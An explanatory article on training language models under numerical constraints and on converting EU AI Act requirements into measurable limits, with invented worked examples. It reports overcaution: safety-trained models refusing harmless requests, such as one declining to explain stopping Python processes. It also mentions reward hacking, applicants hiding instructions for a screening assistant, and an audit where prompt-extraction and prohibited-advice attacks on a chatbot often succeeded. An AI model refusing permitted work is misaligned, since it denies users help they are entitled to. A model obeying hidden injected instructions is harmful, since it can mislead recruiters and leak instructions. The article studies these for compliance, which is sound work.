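# Training language models under constraints to meet safety, fairness, robustness and transparency requirements

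## What constrained training is and why it is proposed for compliance

Constrained training optimizes a machine-learning model for its main task while keeping certain measured quantities within stated limits. For a language model, the main task might be to give helpful answers, and the limited quantity might be the share of answers that are harmful. Other limits can cover how differently a model treats men and women, or how far its accuracy falls when someone tampers with the input. Researchers have proposed the method for compliance because laws such as the European Union's AI Act contain requirements that a developer may not trade away for better performance, and such requirements are natural to express mathematically as limits.

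### How developers train a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the three tokens of an answer, the answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A chatbot usually draws its tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A safety requirement for a language model is therefore usually a statement about probabilities or rates.

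In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to a very large body of existing text. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. For example, it may respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of such questions are common in its data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset. In instruction fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with good answers and raise the probability of those answers, token by token.

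Some qualities are easier to recognise than to write down, and for these developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$. The usual version assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the scores:

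$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Once the reward model is ready, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score is only a stand-in for human judgement, and training that pushes it too far can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 therefore hold the model close to a reference model, which is usually the instruction-tuned version from which RLHF started. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. Training then maximises

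$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and answers. The developer picks $\beta$ beforehand, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. This formula contains a price for drift and no maximum amount of drift.

### Objective, constraint, threshold and penalty

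A developer might be asked to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping harmful answers to at most 2% of the total. Helpfulness is the objective, the quantity to maximize. The constraint combines a measured quantity, the share of harmful answers, with a limit on it, the 2% threshold. A model is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, so a model with 1.8% harmful answers is feasible and one with 5% is not, however helpful it is. If no available model meets the threshold, the problem is infeasible, and somebody has to find a better model or change the requirement.

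Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, write the general problem as follows, leaving out for the moment limits that apply to single inputs:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[\ell_0(\phi(x), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell_i(\phi(x), y)\big] \le c_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $\phi$ is the model, and each $\ell$ is a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better, so minimising $\ell_0$ takes the place of maximising helpfulness. Each $c_i$ is a threshold. Each $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the population of cases over which a quantity is averaged. This population can differ from one line to the next, so a developer may measure helpfulness on everyday questions and harm on a separate collection of dangerous ones. These are average constraints, but the full version of the problem also allows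 pointwise constraints, which must hold for each input separately.

A fixed penalty is another way to limit harmful answers. The developer multiplies the harm rate by a weight, subtracts the result from the helpfulness score, and trains the model to maximise the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A scores 80 for helpfulness and gives 5% harmful answers, while model B scores 74 and gives 1.8%. With a weight of 1 per percentage point, A wins by 75 to 72.2. With a weight of 5, B wins by 65 to 55. Neither calculation uses the 2% threshold, and the developer has to train the model and measure it to find out what harm rate a given weight produces. The drift term in RLHF is a fixed penalty of this kind, although people in the field often call it a constraint.

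### The advocates' case

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) starts its argument from the difference between what developers want a model to do as well as possible and what they must enforce once the model is in use. It cites a growing body of work that already treats safety, answer length, resistance to hostile inputs and the avoidance of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) as constraints when fine-tuning language models.

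Constrained training is attractive for compliance because it is general. Chamon and Ribeiro present a single framework for requirements that are usually studied separately. For fairness, they limit how much a classifier's output may change when only the gender in a person's record changes. For robustness, they limit the average loss on inputs that an attacker has altered. The two constraints differ only in the loss and the population. In their fairness experiment, a small neural network predicted from census-type records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without a constraint, reversing the recorded gender changed the prediction for around 8% of the people in the test set. With a constraint on each record, the predictions were insensitive to gender for over 99% of them. Chamon and Ribeiro also name safety as an application, but their experiments cover only fairness and robustness,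 in classifiers far simpler than a language model. Hounie and colleagues work with small language models.

A second argument for constrained training is that tuning by hand does not scale. *Constrained Learning And Inference* (De Oliveira Chamon, 2021), a doctoral thesis, describes the usual practice as experts tuning one behaviour at a time, with results that seldom carry over to another model or application, and argues that the size of modern systems makes this infeasible. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) repeats the argument for combinations of fairness, robustness, privacy and safety. Each added requirement brings another penalty weight to find by trial and error, and the paper argues that this search becomes unwieldy even for a moderate number of requirements. With constraints, the developer specifies the required levels and the training procedure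 sets the weights.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien make the argument most relevant to compliance in *Position* (2025, revised October 2026). They hold that a stated threshold makes success auditable. If the specification caps the harm rate at 2%, an outsider can measure the rate and check whether the model complies. If the specification is a weighted sum, a few more unsafe answers can count as an improvement when helpfulness rises enough to outweigh them, and the developer can relax the requirement without anyone noticing. Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties because there may be no weight that yields the intended model, and because a suitable weight can be hard to find. They still prefer penalties, however, for soft preferences and for quantities with no meaningful threshold.

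The auditability argument is sound, but part of it applies however a model is trained. A regulator can announce a 2% limit and test any finished model's behaviour against it, even if the developer trained the model with a fixed penalty or no safety term at all. Constrained training also uses the threshold to steer the training itself, and it makes the developer commit to a number before seeing the result. Both are useful to an auditor, though neither replaces testing the finished model. The advocates of constrained training are a fairly close group. Ribeiro supervised Chamon's thesis and wrote the 2026 paper with Hounie, and Ramirez and colleagues thank both Hounie and Ribeiro as collaborators. Agreement among their papers is therefore weaker support than the same agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

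Chamon and Ribeiro write in their impact statement that constraints allow models "guaranteed to behave in the desired way", but a few lines later they caution that solutions learned under constraints are "not necessarily safe or fair". Both remarks can be true only if "desired" means no more than what the constraints express. Whether a model is safe or fair therefore depends largely on which constraints someone chose, and Chamon and Ribeiro warn that the policies behind that choice can themselves be a source of bias.

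A model can satisfy the constraint in the 2% example and still give a harmful answer to every dangerous request. If one everyday prompt in a thousand is dangerous and the model answers only those harmfully, its harm rate over everyday prompts is 0.1%, well under the limit. A limit on harm can also miss needless refusals. Safety training often leads models to refuse harmless requests, and a refusal does not count as a harmful answer. Hounie and colleagues therefore add a constraint that the probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. A developer who left out the limit on refusing safe prompts could meet the remaining requirements and still release a model that refuses legitimate requests.

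### Four different claims

A developer might write in a compliance file, "We trained the model with a 2% limit on harmful answers." A reader could take this to mean any of the following.

1. The 2% limit was part of the training problem.
2. The trained model stays within the limit on the training data.
3. The trained model stays within the limit on new data.
4. The deployed system complies with the rule behind the limit.

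No claim on this list implies the next one, and each needs its own evidence.

The training code and settings show that the limit was part of the problem, but not that training reached a solution. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that even finding a neural network that satisfies the constraints can be difficult. Ramirez and colleagues add that constrained methods may oscillate or diverge, and that each training step typically uses only a noisy estimate of the constraint, taken from a small batch of examples. A run with a 2% limit can therefore end at 4%. Measuring the finished model on the training prompts shows whether this happened. The measurement is easy to make, but it is also easy to leave out of a report.

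Suppose the measured harm rate on the training prompts is 1.9%. The rate on new prompts may be higher, because training fitted the model to that particular sample. Chamon and Ribeiro allow for this by calling a model approximately feasible if each average on the underlying population is at most $c_i + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small margin. They require a learning method to return such a model with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In the example, with a margin of half a percentage point and $\delta$ at 5%, the method may have at most a one-in-twenty chance of returning a model that has a harm rate above 2.5% or falls short on helpfulness. This guarantee covers only new prompts from the same population as the training prompts. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can appear compliant during development and violate the requirement in use, and they reply that fixed penalties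 have the same weakness. That is a fair defence of constraints against penalties, but it gives a regulator no evidence that a particular model complies.

The step from new data to the deployed system involves everything around the model. A chatbot usually runs with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation, and often with separate filters that screen users' messages and the model's replies. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, which is ordinary jargon for stopping them. He attributes such failures to deployment settings such as the system prompt as well as to training. Conversely, an operator's instructions can raise the rate of harmful answers above anything the developer measured. Leading models also go through many rounds of training, and a harm rate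 measured after one round may no longer hold after the next.

Even a complete and current measurement of the whole system would show only the share of answers that are harmful under a particular definition. The rule may cover harms that this definition omits, or protect people whose outcomes barely affect an average over all users. If the rule contains no figure, 2% was the developer's own interpretation of it, and a regulator can accept every measurement and still reject that interpretation.

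## Turning a written requirement into a numerical constraint

A constraint needs a measured quantity and a threshold, and most legal requirements for AI supply neither. The main example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A provider that wants to train a model to meet them must first decide what to measure, who or what will judge it, which inputs to cover, what form the constraint will take and what threshold to set.

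### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains no figure for any of the three. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article does not task it with setting required levels.

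In constrained training, an appropriate level is a constraint, but other phrases in Article 15 describe an objective. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk of biased feedback loops "as far as possible". A provider that trains a model to a fixed robustness threshold and stops there may reach an appropriate level without making the system as resilient as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions.

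Article 10, the main provision on bias, concerns data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for "possible biases" that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and the data must be "sufficiently representative". Article 10 sets no maximum difference between the treatment of women and men. Limiting that difference during training could count as an appropriate measure, but providers would still have to examine their data.

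Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The rest of the article, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, lists what the instructions for use must contain. Article 13 is the hardest of the three articles to turn into a number because whether a recruiter can interpret a recommendation depends on the recruiter as well as the model.

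### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026, the deadline some papers still give. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

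Late harmonised standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical standards to support EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

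The first such standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management, which deals with how a company organises its work. The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The standards closer to a model's behaviour were less advanced. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed those on bias, datasets, transparency, human oversight, logging, risk management and cybersecurity as under development. Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), expected public consultation on the bias and dataset drafts to begin only in September. The European draft on measuring accuracy covers computer vision, and the corresponding draft for language processing is international.

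A finished standard may still leave the provider to set the numbers. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* summarises the draft standard's scope as including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". Under this wording, their specification helps determine what counts as a fault.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut that lets CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote if a draft gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, leaving any comments for the next version. An objection to a measurement method could therefore go unanswered until after the first version has legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the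 ombudswoman asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates. The deadlines will apply whether or not the standards are ready, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Providers may have to choose their own measures and thresholds and defend them later.

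### An assistant that screens job applicants

Consider a language-model assistant that reads job applications and writes a short report advising a recruiter whom to interview. All figures for it below are invented. Its provider begins with the safety requirement that the assistant must not write harmful reports.

The provider has to define "harmful". It might count reports that insult an applicant, disclose private information or recommend rejection because of pregnancy or disability. It might also count reports that invent facts, which is probably a much more common fault. A limit of one harmful report in a thousand could be easy to meet if invented facts are excluded but impossible to meet if they are counted.

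Human reviewers cannot apply the definition to every report that a model writes during training, so developers often use a cost model, which works like a reward model but scores harmfulness. If the cost model detects 80% of harmful reports and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.1% means that 0.125% of reports are actually harmful. That error is small, but it could grow during training. For example, if the cost model does not detect politely worded discrimination, training can reduce the measured rate to zero while that discrimination continues.

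The choice of test inputs can matter even more. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company's marketing-text generator with a safety filter that blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs. The same filter let through 34% of misleading claims in a set of 150 tests designed to produce statements that were technically true but deceptive. With a 1% limit on what gets through, the filter would pass when tested on overtly harmful outputs but fail badly on the misleading claims.

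A limit can also take several forms. Suppose the assistant reads 9,000 applications in English and 1,000 in Polish, and overlooks a required qualification in 1% of the English ones and 10% of the Polish ones. It makes 190 errors in 10,000 applications, or 1.9%, so it satisfies an average constraint of 2%. It fails if the 2% limit applies to each language group separately. A pointwise constraint would cap the chance of an error for every single application. A constraint on tail risk, the size and frequency of the worst outcomes, might limit how far the worst-affected 1% of applicants fall in the ranking.

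The threshold is easier to judge as a number of people. If the assistant writes 200,000 reports a year, a 0.1% limit allows 200 harmful ones. The Act does not settle whether 200 is appropriate, and the provider has to argue that it is.

The provider might arrive at these four constraints:

| Requirement | Measured quantity | Judge | Inputs and form | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Share of reports that insult, disclose private information or recommend rejection on unlawful grounds | Trained reviewers, with a cost model during training | Average over a year's applications | At most 0.1% |
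| Fairness | Difference between the shares of women and men recommended for interview | Calculation from the recommendations and recorded sex | Between groups, all applicants | At most 5 percentage points |
| Robustness | Rise in an application's chance of recommendation when its author hides an instruction to the assistant in it | Comparison of repeated runs with and without the instruction | Each application separately | At most 2 percentage points |
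| Transparency | Share of recruiters' predictions, after reading a report, that correctly say whether removing a qualification would change the recommendation | Reruns of the assistant without that qualification | Average over a sample of reports | At least 85% |

The transparency measure depends on tests with recruiters, which cannot be run at every training step. The provider would need a substitute, such as a model that predicts the recruiters' answers, and would have to check it against real recruiters' answers afterwards.

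The fairness constraint in the table is

$$\big|P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{man})\big| \le 0.05$$

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and a panel of experts judges 300 of the women and 400 of the men to be qualified. The assistant recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others, whatever their sex. It therefore recommends 310 women (240 qualified and 70 not) and 380 men (320 qualified and 60 not). The rates are 31% and 38%, so the gap is 7 points and the assistant fails.

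The provider could instead compare only qualified applicants:

$$\big|P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{woman, qualified}) - P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{man, qualified})\big| \le 0.05$$

Among the applicants the panel called qualified, both rates are 80%, so the gap is zero and the same assistant passes. Both this comparison and the one across all applicants are defensible. Comparing only qualified applicants treats equally qualified people alike, but the panel may have underrated women, and this comparison would hide that mistake. Fairness measures often conflict in this way. A compliance file that reports only "a gender gap below five points" leaves out which applicants were compared, and that choice determined whether the assistant passed.

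Measuring a gap also requires knowing who belongs to which group. For ethnic origin, religion or health, this means handling data that has special protection under EU law. The Digital Omnibus moved the permission to use such data for bias correction into a new Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The provider may not pass the data to other parties and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. These safeguards protect applicants but make it hard for an outsider to repeat the measurement on the same records.

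### Two proposals for automated checks

Paul and Nandy's framework converts the Act's high-risk requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically when a company releases or operates an AI system. They accept that the Act supplies no numbers, so their method is to make the company record each number it chooses and the reason for it. For robustness, the company runs a set of attacks and measures the share that the system withstands. That share must reach

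$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop the company will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. With a claim of 95%, a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the threshold is 92%. If the provider had claimed only 88%, the threshold would have been the 90% floor. A provider can therefore lower its threshold by claiming less, but not below the floor. Until the relevant standards exist, the floor is the hardest number to justify, because a general benchmark may contain nothing like the attacks a particular system will face. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their method exposes the subjective choice without removing it.

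For generated text, they replace the word "bias" with eight measurable features, including how positive the advice is, how much it hedges and how hard it is to read. They vary a demographic detail in a request, such as age band or inferred gender, keep the rest the same, and test whether any feature changes. A system passes if no change is statistically significant. But significance depends on how many cases are tested as well as on the size of the bias. Suppose a screening assistant recommends 50% of men and 45% of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about one time in nine, while with 10,000 of each it would almost always do so. A company could therefore pass by testing less, unless the rule also sets a minimum sample size or a limit on the gap itself.

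Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two systems, the marketing generator and a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. It reproduced all four problems that a manual expert audit had found in the generator and all eight in the chatbot. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72. It found that 23% of attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions succeeded, as did 8% of attempts to obtain prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy count both rates as breaches of the robustness threshold, but they give no values for the floor, baseline or tolerance in this case. The results are good evidence that automated checks can save labour, but weak evidence about the thresholds, because Paul and Nandy define a failure by their own reading of the Act, on which no regulator has ruled. The framework tests systems but does not train them.

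Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose to automate the repair as well. They argue that modern AI systems change too quickly for human compliance teams to keep up. A program called the Inspector examines the whole system, including its models, data, documents and logs, and identifies any provision the system breaches and the component at fault. A second program, the Mechanic, then tries to fix the fault, for example by filtering data or fine-tuning the model. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. The Mechanic could also use constrained training to make repairs.

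They have built neither program. Their paper sets design goals and describes a possible benchmark of complete copies of AI systems that human experts have labelled compliant or non-compliant. They concede that the approach depends on compliance having an objective answer, and that it might not be viable if there are real grey areas. Article 15's central requirement is such a grey area. Experts would have to agree on the number that the Act leaves out before they could label a system's robustness as appropriate, so the benchmark cannot supply that number.

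### Duties that training cannot discharge

Many of the Act's duties fall on the organisation and would remain even if the model behaved perfectly. Under Article 13 the instructions for use must give the provider's contact details, the known limits of the system, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Paul and Nandy summarise other articles as covering risk management (Article 9), technical documentation (Article 11), record-keeping (Article 12) and effective oversight by people who can intervene (Article 14). Their framework has 43 checks in six groups. Only two groups, with 14 checks between them, mainly test what a system produces, and some of those 14 require only that a test set or a record exists.

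The company delivered all 12,000 of its chatbot's daily answers without prior review, and staff checked a sample of 50. It did not log the randomness setting for each request, so two identical questions could get contradictory advice with no record to explain why. A lower rate of bad answers would have fixed neither problem. The company also rebuilt the chatbot's searchable document collection three times, and the chatbot's rate of invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over those rebuilds. A limit imposed during training does not prevent such an increase, because the cause arises after training and outside the model.

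Oversight can also have numerical thresholds, but they apply to staff. For their framework, Paul and Nandy calculated how many answers people must review to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and judged 50 far too few. The number depends on what "detect a 5% deviation" means. If 5% of answers are bad, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whereas estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points takes a sample of about 370.

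Some requirements cover both how a system behaves and what its provider documents. Under Article 15, the screening assistant has to be accurate, and its provider has to declare how accurate it is. The research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS turns that article into yes-or-no checks in *Article 15*, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. An inaccurate assistant could pass that check if its provider documented its errors honestly. Similarly, training can help meet Article 14 by making the assistant's reports easier to understand, but the employer still has to give the recruiter the time and authority to overrule them.

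## How training enforces a constraint

Once a provider has chosen a quantity to measure and a limit for it, training has to bring the model within that limit while reducing its performance on the main task as little as possible. The usual method for neural networks is the Lagrangian approach, which gives each constraint a weight and adjusts it during training.

For a limit on harmful answers, write $\ell(\theta)$ for the loss on the main task, $h(\theta)$ for the share of harmful answers and $c$ for the threshold. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

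$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \ell(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(h(\theta) - c\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the largest value $L$ can take as $\lambda$ varies. For a model with 5% harmful answers under a 2% limit, the bracket is positive, so $L$ grows without bound as $\lambda$ grows. For a model with 1.8%, the bracket is negative, so $L$ is largest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the loss. The minimum therefore lies among the models that meet the limit, at the one with the lowest loss.

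### A training run with a 2% limit

Suppose the multiplier starts at zero. The trainer also picks a dual step size $\eta$, which sets how fast the multiplier moves, and here it is 10. Each training step begins with a measurement. The model answers a batch of prompts, and a cost model judges 5% of the answers harmful. The multiplier then changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(h - c)\big)$$

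The violation is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the multiplier rises by 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. Finally, the trainer moves the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers $\ell + 0.3h$, and the next step starts with a new measurement. With invented harm rates, the run might continue like this:

| Step | Measured harm rate | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | +0.30 | 0.30 |
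| 2 | 4.4% | +0.24 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 3.6% | +0.16 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2.8% | +0.08 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2.3% | +0.03 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1.9% | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 2.0% | 0 | 0.80 |

The multiplier settles at 0.80. At that weight, a change that adds one percentage point of harmful answers is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.008. The trainer chose the 2% limit but not the multiplier, which was adjusted during training to the value that holds this model at that limit.

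Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe the version for RLHF. An answer with reward $r$ and cost $s$ gets the combined score $r - \lambda s$, and the rest of the model update is ordinary RLHF, including the price for drifting from the reference model. Some methods take only a few model updates between changes of the multiplier. Others train the model almost to completion each time, which is expensive. A third group calculates the multiplier in advance, because for any fixed $\lambda$ the ideal model has a known formula:

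$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - \lambda s)/\beta}$$

Li and colleagues object that a real network may be unable to match this ideal. A multiplier calculated for the ideal model could then be wrong for the one the developer trains.

The measurements are also noisy. If a model's true harm rate is 2%, about 13% of batches of 100 answers contain no harmful answers, and about 14% contain four or more. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, reduced this noise in a fairness experiment by measuring the constraints on the whole training set before each change to the multipliers. Their ten constraints required a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Training cut the largest gap from 20% to about 1.7%, but no variant closed it. They suspect that the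 model updates, which still used small batches, conflicted with one another.

### The case against fixed penalties

If the dual step size were zero, the multiplier would stay at its starting value, and the procedure would amount to training with a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues compare the two approaches on the simple problem of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$.

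When $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the best choice is the largest $x$ that the limit allows, because $\cos x$ falls as $x$ rises. This is $x = \arcsin 0.6 \approx 0.644$, where $\cos x = 0.8$. A fixed penalty with weight $w$ replaces the problem with minimising $\cos x + w \sin x$. That curve is arch-shaped over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends. Its value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $w$ at $x = \pi/2$. Any weight below 1 therefore gives $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ is far over the limit. Any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which meets the limit but has the worst possible value of $\cos x$. The two ends tie at a weight of exactly 1, so no weight gives the best choice of $x \approx 0.644$.

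The constrained solution's multiplier is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} = 0.75$, but it does not work as a penalty weight either, because with $w = 0.75$ the constrained solution is the highest point of the arch.

The same thing can happen when choosing between language models. Suppose, with invented figures, that training could produce model A, with a helpfulness score of 80 and 5% harmful answers, model B, with 70 and 2%, or model C, with 66 and 0%. Under a 2% limit, B is the best choice. If the developer instead subtracts a penalty from the score for each percentage point of harmful answers, B beats C only if the penalty weight is below 2 and beats A only if it is above 3.3, so no weight selects B. Developers can rarely check for this pattern in advance because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, they would have to solve the constrained problem first. Theorems on the duality gap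 limit how much can be lost in this way when a model is flexible enough.

A penalty weight that works may exist and still be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier trained on 400 points, split evenly between two classes, and required to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from zero to 100, as dual step sizes and as penalty weights. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to the target, with an accuracy of 84%. None of the penalty weights did. Weights up to 1 left the average at 54% or lower, and the next weight, 2.15, overshot to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. Without the requirement, the classifier was right on 99.75% of the points, so the requirement itself lowered accuracy and the badly chosen weight lowered it further.

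In all 15 successful runs, the multiplier ended between 1.83 and 1.86. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search of the gap between 1 and 2.15, where these values fall, may well find a penalty weight that works. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a dual step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight, but unlike the cosine example, it does not show that a penalty must fail.

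They also repeated an earlier experiment on sparsity, in which a small network for recognising handwritten digits could keep at most 50% of its connections active. Finding a penalty weight took seven complete training runs, which left 84.5%, 25.3%, 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5% of the connections active. According to the earlier work they cite, a constrained method can solve the problem in one run.

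Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs because they continued until they were within one percentage point of 50%. Their final network is half a point over the limit. Their second run had already met the limit, and accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven, so a developer who only had to comply could have stopped after two. Precision matters more when overshooting does harm, as it would if a chatbot began to refuse legitimate requests.

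Adjusting the multiplier added 1.6% to training time in the sparsity setting, where a run took about eight minutes, and 5.2% for the classifier, where a run took about five seconds. The extra work is a few arithmetic operations per constraint, so its share of training time should shrink as models grow. If one run replaces several, the method saves a great deal of computing.

### Why the multiplier can overshoot

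Plain multiplier updates also fail on the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues report that, depending on the limit, $x$ either oscillated around the right answer without settling or stopped at an end of the interval. Adjusting the weight therefore does not solve every problem on which a fixed penalty fails.

Delay causes part of the trouble. Sohrabi and colleagues explain that the multiplier adds up past violations, so it is large after a long period over the limit and stays large for a while after the model complies. Suppose the model in the 2% example had responded more slowly, with measured harm rates of 5%, 5%, 4.5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. The multiplier would have reached 1.15 by the time the model met the limit, although 0.80 is enough to hold it there. The excess weight pushes the harm rate further down, perhaps to 1%, and the model may refuse more harmless requests. At 1%, the multiplier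 falls by only 0.1 per step and needs four steps to drop below 0.80. It may then fall too far, so the harm rate climbs back over 2% and the cycle repeats.

In *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (2021), Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova compare the multiplier to the potential energy of an oscillating system. They warn that a researcher can make an oscillating run look successful by choosing when to stop it. For compliance, stopping at a good moment is acceptable in itself, because the developer releases one saved model and can test it. But if the developer picks that model for its low harm rate on a noisy batch, its true rate is probably higher than measured.

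Li and colleagues show the circling in its barest form. Take two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and let one player raise the product $xy$ by changing $x$ while the other lowers it by changing $y$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$. Each step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, $(x, y)$ spirals outwards by about 0.5% per step. Standard guarantees for constrained RLHF cover only the average over all the steps of a run, but developers normally deploy the model from the last step.

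### Damping and added curvature

A damped update also takes into account whether the violation is growing or shrinking. Writing $g_t$ for the violation at step $t$, it is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\, g_t + \omega\,(g_t - g_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the damping coefficient. Suppose the violation falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5, with $\eta = 10$ and $\omega = 20$. The plain update would add 0.15 to the multiplier. The damping term subtracts 0.30, so the multiplier falls by 0.15 even though the model is still over the limit. If the violation had instead grown from 1.5 points to 3, the multiplier would have risen by 0.60 instead of 0.30. Engineers use the same rule, called a PI controller, to steer machines towards a set value. Degrave and Korshunova trace damping in machine learning to a 1988 paper by John Platt and Alan Barr.

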